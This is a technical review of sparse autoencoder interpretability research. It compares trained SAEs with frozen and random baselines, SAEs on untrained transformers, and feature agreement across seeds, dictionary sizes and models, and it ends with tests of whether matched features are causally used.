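The researchers compared sparse autoencoders with random controls on four scores, three of which were explained variance, interpretability and probing. For interpretability, a language model describes a feature from text that activates it, and a second model uses the description to guess which of 100 other passages activate it. For probing, the researchers pick the one feature (or five) that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measure how accurately a simple classifier can tell the two apart using only the chosen features.

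The fourth score, editing, uses a test called RAVEL. The researchers use a trained mask to select feature values from one word, such as "Tokyo", and copy them to another, such as "Paris". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

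These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

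The interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Results were similar for JumpReLU SAEs, whose explained variance was 0.85 when fully trained, 0.79 with a soft-frozen decoder and 0.58 with a frozen one. TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not extend to Gemma either, because its frozen versions were also competitive there.

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across two designs and three choices of model and layer, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing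 and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three seeds.

The interpretability and probing scores depend only on the SAE's code, which the encoder produces. When the decoder is frozen, training can still shape what activates each feature, so a good probing score from that version is not surprising. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for these two scores, and it does worse. Its one-feature probing accuracy is 0.638, where guessing gives 0.5, and only about 30% of its features have an interpretability score above 0.7. It is still striking that so many random features are interpretable. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance, which would help to explain the probing score.

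Editing and reconstruction depend on the decoder, so the frozen decoder is the relevant control for them. Freezing the decoder loses about a third of the explained variance and lowers the editing score from 0.720 to 0.554. That is close to the roughly 0.5 expected from making no edit, which is the average of 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone.

That floor also explains some of the ties elsewhere. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing, including the fully trained SAEs. One frozen SAE on Llama scored 0.485 even though it had failed to train, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.5. The editing test can hardly distinguish a working SAE from a broken one in those layers, so ties there are weak evidence about learned directions.

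### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The tie that is hardest to dismiss is the soft-frozen decoder's editing score on layer 12, which is well above the floor. Whether it undermines inheritance depends on how random a soft-frozen direction really is. If r is the starting direction, the final direction can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a direction at right angles to r that training is free to choose. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size, so a learned part of length 0.6 is roughly 29 times as large as chance would give. If u points along one of the model's features, the SAE's direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature.

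Korznikov and colleagues argue that the constraint leaves almost no room for learning. They calculate that the probability of a given model feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match between a soft-frozen direction and a model feature unless the SAE happened to start near that feature, but it still allows partial matches, which can combine into a close one. Suppose sixteen SAE features share the same learned part u but have unrelated starting directions. In their average, the learned part still has length 0.6, but the random parts mostly cancel and shrink from 0.8 to about 0.8/√16 = 0.2. The average therefore has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with u.

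Their own experiments with tighter limits support this reading. The table adds the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start:

| Lowest cosine similarity allowed with the start | Longest possible learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
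| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that probing and editing scores hardly change when the minimum cosine similarity between decoder directions and their random starting directions is lowered from 0.95 to 0.80. Lowering it from 1, where the decoder is frozen, to 0.95 has a larger effect. The learned part of each direction then has a length of at most 0.31, but it recovers about 62% of the explained variance and about 75% of the editing score lost by freezing the decoder. The learned part must be responsible, since the rest of each direction is random. Probing scores show no similar recovery, which is consistent with probing's dependence on the encoder.

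The soft-frozen results suggest that an SAE can score well while most of each decoder direction is left over from its random start, which is worrying for anyone who measures angles. They are poor evidence that decoder directions don't matter. Korznikov and colleagues chose the 0.8 limit because they saw that directions also moved little early in ordinary training. A JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training steps, against 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions had barely moved. After 10% of training, their cosine similarities with the start were still around 0.8. The researchers suggest that SAEs may be in a "lazy" regime, where small adjustments to random vectors account for most of the performance, though they don't report how far the directions had moved by the end.

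Leftover randomness of this kind would shrink every inherited angle towards 90 degrees. For two directions of the form 0.8r + 0.6u with unrelated starts, the cosine similarity is

d₁ · d₂ ≈ 0.36 (u₁ · u₂)

plus noise of about 0.02. Two model features with a cosine similarity of 0.5 would appear in the dictionary with 0.18. That is still about nine times the noise, so one could tell that the features are related, and the order of similarities would survive. Their sizes would not. A researcher who took the dictionary's angles at face value would conclude that the model's features are much closer to perpendicular than they are.

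### Directions with only the right spread

An SAE could also reflect a real but very coarse property of the model's geometry, by having more of its directions in the dimensions where activations vary most. Korznikov and colleagues tested two frozen decoders, one without this property and one with it. The first had random directions spread evenly over all dimensions. For the second, they estimated the covariance of the activations from 100,000 tokens of text, drew random vectors with that covariance and scaled them to length 1. The second decoder therefore matches the overall spread of the model's activations but isn't fitted to any individual feature.

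| Model and layer (BatchTopK) | Even spread | The activations' spread | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.852 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 0.404 | 0.555 | 0.887 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 0.268 | 0.426 | 0.805 |

Copying the spread closes about 30% of the gap in explained variance in each case. Closing the rest requires directions that training has adjusted. The spread makes almost no difference to editing on layer 12, where the even dictionary scores 0.562 and the one that copies the spread scores 0.554. Probing scores rise or fall by about 0.02, depending on the layer.

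Some of a trained dictionary's success comes from the covariance of the activations, which can be measured without an SAE and is not evidence of separate concepts. The uneven spread that Li and colleagues found in decoder directions could come entirely from this covariance, because a dictionary drawn from it would have an uneven spread before any training. But the spread alone cannot explain why trained decoders reconstruct and edit so much better than frozen ones on layer 12.

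Drawing vectors from the covariance did not help encoders. On that layer, a frozen BatchTopK encoder drawn this way had an explained variance of only 0.112, compared with 0.475 for one whose vectors were evenly scattered. This is probably because many of the vectors drawn from the covariance point near the same few dominant dimensions, so they respond to the same inputs.

### Untrained transformers

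A frozen SAE still receives activations from a trained language model. Heap and colleagues removed the model's learning instead. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at initialization, before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix, including the token embeddings, replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
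- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a control in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector each time a token occurs, so that no token has a consistent embedding

Their main score also tests descriptions written by a language model. A judge reads a feature's description and passages with certain tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the chance that the judge ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

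In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the randomized versions overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control stayed near 0.5. The randomized versions were also much closer to the trained model than to the control in explained variance and in the similarity between activations and their reconstructions. The match was weaker in small models, where the randomized versions had relatively low scores.

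The control suggests that the scores depend on each token having a consistent starting vector. Even with random embeddings, a transformer gives a token the same starting vector every time, and the residual stream carries that vector through all the layers, so an SAE can find a direction for "the" or "file" at any depth. Features that respond to a single token are also among the easiest to describe and check. When the control makes the starting vectors inconsistent but keeps the trained weights, the scores fall sharply.

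The size of the dictionary may explain why the match improves in larger models. Heap and colleagues gave each SAE 64 features per model dimension. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, so its SAEs have about 262,000 features, or about five for every token in its vocabulary of about 50,000. The smallest model has 512 dimensions, which gives about 33,000 features. That is fewer than the number of tokens, so some features must cover several tokens.

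One measure did separate the trained model from the randomized ones. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a feature most, calculated the share p_t of its activation that fell on each token t, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. It rose with depth in the trained model, which is expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but not in the randomized versions. However, entropy doesn't measure abstractness, because it was high throughout the control, where features had nothing consistent to respond to. Another common measure is how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. This measure could not be compared, because a randomized model predicts badly with either the original activations or the reconstructions.

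Heap and colleagues considered two ways in which sparse structure could arise without training. First, it could come from the input. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then a random layer W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions from D to WD but keeps the same sparse code z. Second, a random network could create sparsity itself. When Heap and colleagues fed structureless random vectors into an untrained two-layer network, SAEs could code the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs were sparse. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

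The first possibility also affects geometry in a way that the interpretability scores don't capture. A random matrix roughly preserves angles in a high-dimensional space, so in the version with trained embeddings, related words could remain close together after several random layers. An SAE trained on those layers' activations might show clusters of related words that come from the embeddings alone. A cluster in a middle layer of a real model might likewise be just the arrangement of its embeddings, carried forward by the residual stream. Such a cluster would reflect inherited structure, but it wouldn't be evidence that the middle layers had computed anything.

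Critics of the result mostly accepted the numbers but disputed their significance. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that all three example features shown for the random models responded to single tokens. The thread also quotes Anthropic's first SAE paper, from 2023, for which researchers had already trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. That SAE also found many single-token features, but the researchers could not make sense of most of the others and concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. Heap and colleagues report that the interpretability scores in that study did distinguish trained from random models, and that SAEs for transformers trained on chess found much more meaningful structure than SAEs for random ones. They claim only that an average interpretability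 score cannot show that SAEs learn something from trained models.

### How precise the scores are

Some near-ties may exist because the tests are too imprecise to detect a difference. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, evaluated the same Gemma SAE five times, changing only the random seed of each test. For one-feature probing of the kind Korznikov and colleagues used, two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The frozen decoder trailed the fully trained SAE by 0.029 on layer 12, which is below that threshold. For five-feature probing, the threshold is 0.012, and the fully trained SAE led by at least 0.052. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds, which reduces this noise but adds variation between training runs. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead of five and can detect one-feature differences of 0.004,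 but Korznikov and colleagues did not use it.

Even a precise probe can miss large differences between dictionaries. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and gave each probe 16 features. The probes were more than 0.99 accurate for nearly all the SAEs. Yet when Chanin matched each decoder direction to a different true feature direction, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. With fewer features, probe accuracy tracked recovery of the true directions fairly well, with rank correlations of up to about 0.76 for single features. A probing score is therefore some evidence of recovery, though weak.

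Chanin also tested the opposite of a random control, an SAE built from the true directions and activations. On one test, which measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier, this perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. A high score on this test is therefore not good evidence that an SAE has found the true directions, however random SAEs score.

### Controls for angles and clusters

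None of the four scores in the frozen-SAE experiments measures the angles between features or whether related features cluster. A frozen decoder's angles are arbitrary by design, so if it does well on a score, a dictionary can do well on that score without inheriting the model's geometry. Such scores are therefore not evidence of inheritance. But the experiments aren't direct evidence against patterns such as the clusters that Li and colleagues found, because Korznikov and colleagues didn't look for those patterns in their frozen SAEs.

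An SAE trained with a frozen random decoder would be a stronger control for those clusters than the original one. Li and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones but kept the activity of the trained SAE, so there was no reason for features with similar directions to be active together. When the decoder is frozen during training, the encoder adapts to the random directions, and features with similar directions may well respond to the same text. If clusters of co-active features matched regions of space in that SAE too, the match would be a product of SAE training.

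SynthSAEBench could supply the other half of the test. Its true directions are random and nearly perpendicular, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately left out any more complex geometry, although related features do occur together. If the directions learned by an SAE trained on this data clustered more than chance overlap would produce, the SAE would have to have added that structure. Absorption and hedging are both likely to add some.

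*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* measures how similar the decoder directions of SAEs trained from different random seeds are, and compares this with the similarity of purely random dictionaries. When SAEs were trained with limited compute, their reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of their decoders was still within 1.5% of the random value.

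## Whether separately trained autoencoders find the same features

Retraining an SAE from a different random start also tests where its dictionary's directions come from. If the model's activations determine the directions, the retrained SAE should learn the same ones. Changing only the dictionary's size should also leave the directions the same, except that a larger dictionary has room for extra features.

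Agreement between two runs doesn't prove that a feature came from the model, because training can produce the same error in both. In the Detroit example, absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting point, so ten SAEs trained from different seeds could all learn the composite and agree perfectly on an angle that the model does not have.

Two SAEs can also agree because they share a starting point. For example, two SAEs might have soft-frozen directions of the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is the learned part. Their cosine similarity is 0.64 if they share r but their learned parts are unrelated, and only 0.36 if they learned the same u from unrelated starts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think that another group's success in matching features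 between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this.

### Changing only the seed

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run need not correspond to feature 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired features across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

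Their main test compared two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, trained on the output of a feedforward block in the middle of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. By this definition, they shared 42% of their features. A blog post from EleutherAI, the group behind the study, reports 53% for what looks like the same comparison, so the figure may be sensitive to details. In the largest model, Llama 3 8B, the share was the 30% mentioned earlier.

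The unshared features were still somewhat related. Features whose two pairings disagreed had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to their partners. In 768 dimensions, a random direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 to its best match among 32,768 others. Some of the excess may come from both dictionaries favouring the dimensions in which activations vary most.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight others. So features must differ greatly in how often they recur, with some appearing in nearly every run and many in hardly any.

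The share also depended on how they trained the SAE:

| Change | Share of features found in both runs |
|---|---|
| Larger dictionary | Falls |
| More active features per token | Falls |
| Longer training | Rises |
| L1 penalty instead of TopK | Rises |
| First or last layers instead of middle ones | Falls |

The effect of longer training suggests that remnants of the random initialization cause some of the disagreement. If two SAEs learn the same direction u from unrelated starts, the cosine similarity between their features is the square of the learned part's length. That length must reach 0.84 for the pair to pass the 0.7 threshold, so two features could have largely converged on u and still count as different.

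Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption isn't the main reason separate runs learn different features. Sparser SAEs and longer training both produce more absorption, yet both increased the overlap between runs. But absorption would reduce overlap only if it differed between runs. If every run absorbs the same features, absorption could even raise the overlap, so this evidence is little help in judging whether the shared features are free of it.

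The advantage of L1 penalties is large. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier studies, including a draft of Leask and colleagues' paper, in which SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared more than 90% of their features. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. A strong shared bias would also make features stable, so this agreement does not show that ReLU features are truer. TopK recovered nearly all the true directions in the synthetic data with equally common features, so two seeds there would have agreed. TopK is therefore not inherently unstable, and the disagreement between its seeds on Pythia suggests that Pythia's activations are harder to decode than the synthetic data, or that training stopped too early.

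Features that appeared in more training runs were easier to interpret on average, but many that appeared only once also had clear meanings. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short strings inside longer words. Anyone who trained only that other SAE might have missed the country-name feature.

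### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they used a method they call stitching, in which they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error should fall if a feature carries information that the small SAE lacks, and rise if the small SAE already represents that information, because the reconstruction then counts it twice.

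An earlier account by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. They divided the larger SAE's features by their highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller one:

| Highest cosine similarity | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

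Adding all 657 novel features to the small SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of these features responded to "make sure". The most similar feature in the small SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, responded to words such as "suggest" and "note".

The small SAE was incomplete, although the 0.7 threshold could misclassify composites. A direction made of three perpendicular features in equal parts has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the small SAE had all three. But adding such a direction to the small SAE should then usually raise the error, and only 29 of the 657 did. Random seeds are also unlikely to explain most of the novel features, because small ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds overlap heavily.

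The larger SAE's remaining features mostly represented information that the small SAE already captured, but in finer detail. Leask and colleagues linked features across the two SAEs whenever their cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, and swapped each linked group as a unit. Adding novel features raised L0, while the swaps lowered it on average, as expected if the larger SAE's extra features described the same information more sparsely. Some of the larger SAE's features were linked to several in the small SAE, as "blue square" would be to "blue" and "square".

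To break such features into parts, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features, with about four active for each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

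The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts leave a lot out. Suppose this average holds for the Einstein direction, which has length 1, and that its six parts are perpendicular and equally long. Each part then has length 0.30, because 6 × 0.30² is about 0.55. The remainder has length √0.45 ≈ 0.67, more than twice that of any part. It may be noise, or it may distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists.

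The meta-SAE would also find these parts whether or not the model itself has an Einstein feature. If the model has none, the SAE may have built one from parts so that fewer features would be active. Alternatively, the model may have an Einstein feature that lies near "scientist" and "Germany" because of what they have in common. Leask and colleagues did find that the meta-SAE's features resembled those of a 3,072-feature SAE trained directly on activations, so the parts are at least not unique to the meta-SAE.

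The days of the week are an example of a group that persists while its members change. In a comment on the stitching post, a co-author reported that a single feature for days of the week in the 768-feature SAE splits into features for individual days, and some for several days, in the 49,152-feature SAE. The single feature lies close to the average of the individual day features. Averaging evenly spaced points on a circle cancels their positions around the circle and leaves what they share, so the small SAE had apparently found the direction for "some day of the week" but not the circle. Another commenter proposed sorting split features by how often they are active together, the same idea as using Ising couplings to tell capture from shattering.

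### Making dictionaries agree

Restricting the directions an SAE can learn can make its dictionaries more stable. The archetypal SAE, the design behind Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary, allows only weighted averages of real activations. Two runs are then limited to the same set of directions, so they have fewer ways to differ.

However, the allowed set may exclude the correct direction. In the Detroit example, the activations for US cities are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Any weighted average of these has the form (1, t), with t between 0 and 1, so it cannot point along (0, 1), the part that Detroit adds to "US city". An archetypal SAE could learn the "US city" direction and the composite, and would do so with every seed. Subtracting the average activation first would change which directions it could reach, but the rule would still limit them. In this example, the restriction makes the SAE more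 stable by building in the same error that absorption produces.

Researchers can also train two SAEs with different seeds and penalize differences between their features. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Marks and others that improved TopK SAEs this way. The method requires training a second SAE, and agreement between the two isn't independent evidence because training optimizes for it. Comparing them with a third SAE trained without the penalty would be a fairer test.

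### Changing the model

A model feature could also be an accident of one training run. Testing this requires comparing SAEs trained on different models, whose activations may not use the same coordinates. In the single-author preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m trained with different random seeds. An SAE trained on one version failed on the others, with negative explained variance from the second layer onward.

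For each pair of models, McCann then fitted the rotation that brought their activations for the same text closest together. After this rotation, the original SAE's explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

Two models could plausibly differ by a random rotation, since no axis of the residual stream is special and each model starts from its own random weights. If that were the only difference, the angles between features would be the same in both models. Under Yao and colleagues' analysis, any general claim about angles requires this.

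However, McCann also reports that the decoder directions of separately trained SAEs matched across models before any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with the rest. A random rotation in 512 dimensions leaves almost every direction nearly perpendicular to where it was, so the best matches should be no better than chance:

| Network | Dimensions | SAE features | Best match expected by chance | Average best match reported |
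|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bracket-matching transformer | 64 | 512 or 2,048 | About 0.4 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 4,096 | About 0.16 | 0.91–0.93 |

McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But a decoder has to reconstruct activations in its own model's coordinates, so if the activations rotate, the learned decoder directions should rotate with them. This should hold even if the directions were concentrated in a few dimensions, because the rotation would move those dimensions too.

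A shared starting point would explain both results. If all the SAEs started from the same random directions and then learned unrelated things, an average cosine similarity of 0.92 would mean that each direction had moved only about 16 degrees from its start, a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Such a small change is plausible for SAEs trained on only 65,536 tokens of text, compared with 8 billion for Paulo and Belrose. McCann does not say whether the SAEs shared a seed.

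A simple check is to apply the fitted rotation to one of the decoders. This should improve the match if the decoders contain the same features in rotated coordinates, but reduce it to near chance if the match comes from a shared initialization. Training each SAE from its own seed would also settle which explanation is right.

The recovery of explained variance is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks. McCann fed the small transformer's SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and it reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. An SAE can therefore score well on data that contains none of the model's features, as long as the mean and covariance match. In an informal summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says the rotation account would be false if rotation did not improve reconstruction for some pair of large models.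 This test is too easy to pass, because merely aligning the directions of greatest variance would probably improve on a negative score.

A better measure is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. For Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activations in the two models rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, between 15% and 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. So a rotation recovers part of what the models have in common, but many features still don't match, and some of the difference between the models isn't a rotation.

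The coordinates are less of a problem when one model is a further-trained version of the other. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* compares dictionaries from before and after language models learn to handle images, for three models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Each new SAE starts from the original model's dictionary and continues training on the adapted model's activations, so the researchers can compare features that have the same number. They checked that these features still corresponded by matching the full dictionaries.

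They call a feature "adapted" if it responds to visual input and its decoder direction is among the 25% that changed most. By this definition, about 5% of features had adapted in the Llama-based model, 20% in the Gemma-based one and 13% in the Qwen-based one. These figures do not measure how much each dictionary changed, because a quarter of the directions always count as having changed most. Just over half of all features responded to visual input. If that share held in each model and was unrelated to how far a direction moved, about 13% of features would count as adapted however little the dictionary changed.

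Starting from the old dictionary also favours agreement, for the same reason a shared seed does. A high cosine similarity could mean that the model kept the feature, or that moving the feature's direction would have reduced the training loss very little. Interpreting a change requires knowing how far the directions would drift if training continued on the original model.

### Three explanations for disagreement

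When two SAEs trained on the same model learn different features, the cause may be noise. Training can converge to many different solutions, and feature directions can retain much of their random initialization. Alternatively, the model may have more features than either dictionary can hold, so each SAE learns a different selection. Or the two SAEs may cover the same curved shape with different sets of features, as the rotated dictionaries do for the disc.

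Paulo and Belrose's results do not fit the simplest version of the selection account, in which every SAE draws its features at random from one fixed pool. Two dictionaries of the same size would then share a fraction of their features equal to their size divided by the pool's. An overlap of 42% at 32,768 features would imply a pool of about 78,000, and dictionaries twice as large would share 84%, but the measured overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The account could still be correct if some features are much easier to find than others and larger dictionaries include more of the rare or finely divided ones.

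Curved shapes pose a similar problem. Suppose two SAEs each cover a circle with seven evenly spaced features, but one set is rotated by half a step. Each feature is then about 26 degrees from its nearest counterpart, and their cosine similarity of 0.90 would pass the threshold. With three features per circle, the largest possible gap is 60 degrees, and the cosine similarity of 0.5 would fail. So different coverings of simple circles probably explain few of the unmatched features, though shapes that occupy more dimensions could explain more.

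One could separate the three explanations by taking the unmatched features from one SAE and testing them against the other:

| Test | Noise | Different selections | Different coverings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the feature to the other SAE | Little or no improvement | Error falls | Little or no improvement |
| Rebuild its direction from a few of the other SAE's features that are active on the same tokens | Poor match | Poor match | Good match |
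| Look for it in more seeds and larger dictionaries | Rarely returns | Returns | Its neighbours return, and so does the subspace |

The rebuilding test needs a limit on the number of features, because 768 independent directions can rebuild any vector in a 768-dimensional space. It also needs a baseline. The best four of 32,768 random features would account for only about 9% of a direction's squared length, so four autoencoder features that accounted for most of it would be good evidence of a shared shape.

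Researchers have already done part of the first test by stitching together SAEs of different sizes. Nearly all the novel features reduced the error, which favours the explanation that SAEs select different features. Stitching together SAEs of the same size trained with different seeds would show whether the unmatched features in Paulo and Belrose's study also carry information that the other SAE lacks.

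## Whether a feature that matches in direction is one the model uses

A model might not use an SAE feature even if the SAE learned that feature from every seed and it pointed exactly along one of the model's own directions. Saying that the SAE found the model's feature involves three claims: the decoder direction is right, the SAE feature fires when the model's feature is present, and the model's later computation depends on that direction. Cosine similarity between decoder directions tests only the first.

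Removing feature i from an SAE's reconstruction changes the activation by −z_i d_i, where z_i is how strongly the feature fires and d_i is its decoder direction. If this change is small, the model's output changes by about

−z_i J d_i

where J is the matrix of slopes of the output with respect to the activation. Each claim concerns one part of this formula. Even if d_i is exactly right, removing the feature does nothing when z_i is zero, or when J d_i is zero because no later layer reads that direction. The encoder determines z_i and the decoder determines d_i, and in most SAEs the two have separate weights, so training can get one right and the other wrong.

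### Same direction, different behaviour

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that features from two SAEs can match in direction but not in when they fire, or the reverse, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, two SAEs might each split a direction d into one feature for legal text and one for all other text. The legal feature from one SAE then has a cosine similarity of 1 with the other-text feature from the other SAE, yet the two never fire together. In the reverse case, if two perpendicular model features always occur together at equal strength, the SAE features for them fire on the same tokens but have a cosine similarity of 0.

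Two features with perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output. Suppose the directions are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. A unit of either raises the output by 1, so J d₁ and J d₂ are equal, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the activations. If J is the same for every token, the similarity of two features' effects is the cosine similarity of J d₁ and J d₂ multiplied by a measure, from 0 to 1, of how consistently the features fire together. In a real transformer J varies from token to token, so this product is only a guide.

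Suvorikova and colleagues also compared SAEs trained with different seeds on a tiny model that writes children's stories. Two features, one from each SAE, responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". They used a method that divides each feature's activity among its counterparts in the other SAE. It assigned almost 99% of the first feature's activity to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's activity. So one feature can be nearly contained in a much broader one.

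### The angle between encoder and decoder

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports the angle between a feature's encoder vector and its decoder direction for several families of SAEs. The median angle ranged from 24 to 50 degrees across families.

If a feature's encoder vector is 50 degrees from its decoder direction, the feature can stay off even when that direction is present in the activation. Suppose the decoder direction is (1, 0), the encoder vector is (0.64, −0.77) and the bias is zero. The activation (3, 0) has a dot product of 1.92 with the encoder vector, so the feature fires. The activation (3, 3) has the same component along the decoder direction, but its dot product with the encoder vector is 1.92 − 2.31 = −0.39, so the feature stays off.

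Sometimes the encoder should do this to avoid picking up an overlapping feature. But in the Detroit example, the same kind of gap was an error caused by absorption, so we can't tell from the angle alone whether the encoder is correcting for overlap or missing cases it should detect.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* attributes the gap to sparsity. Activations cluster around their average direction, so an encoder vector pointing that way would fire on nearly everything, and training therefore makes encoder vectors almost perpendicular to the average. The measured angles to the average were 88 to 93 degrees for encoder vectors, which fits this explanation. But they were 90 to 94 degrees for decoder vectors, which do not control firing, and random vectors would also be close to 90 degrees. The angles are therefore weak evidence that sparsity causes the gap, though it may well contribute.

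### An audit with known features

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested all three claims in a toy model like those of Elhage and colleagues, where the true features are known. The model compresses 32 features into eight dimensions, representing 22 of them well and dropping the rest. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction. A feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

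Bal then intervened on each match. For ablation, Bal used an input with only one true feature, set the matching SAE feature to zero, and ran the result through the toy model's output stage. The score, called specificity, is the drop in the intended output divided by the average change in the other outputs. For steering, Bal used an input without the true feature and switched the SAE feature on. A match is "causally inert" if the SAE feature never fires when the true feature is present.

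One SAE used four active features per input and recovered everything. The other used 13, far more than the data needed, and served as a degraded example. Bal later repeated the experiment with settings that make each run exactly reproducible:

| | Good SAE (k = 4) | Degraded SAE (k = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| First run: inert, out of all 22 matches | 2 (9%) | 17 (77%) |
| First run: median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 0 |
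| Second run: matches at 0.90 or above | 22 | 18 |
| Second run: inert among those | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Second run: median ablation specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |

Bal's abstract describes the 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but it is a share of all 22 best matches, regardless of how close they were. Bal names only one of the 17 that passed, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. SAEs with 13 active features had recovered only 11% of the true features on average, or two or three of the 22. The second run is a better test of the intended question, and its figure is 17%. Even this figure deserves caution, because the share of true features recovered rose from about 11% to 82% between the runs. Bal attributes the change to different numerical settings, but it is far larger than the variation across the three original seeds.

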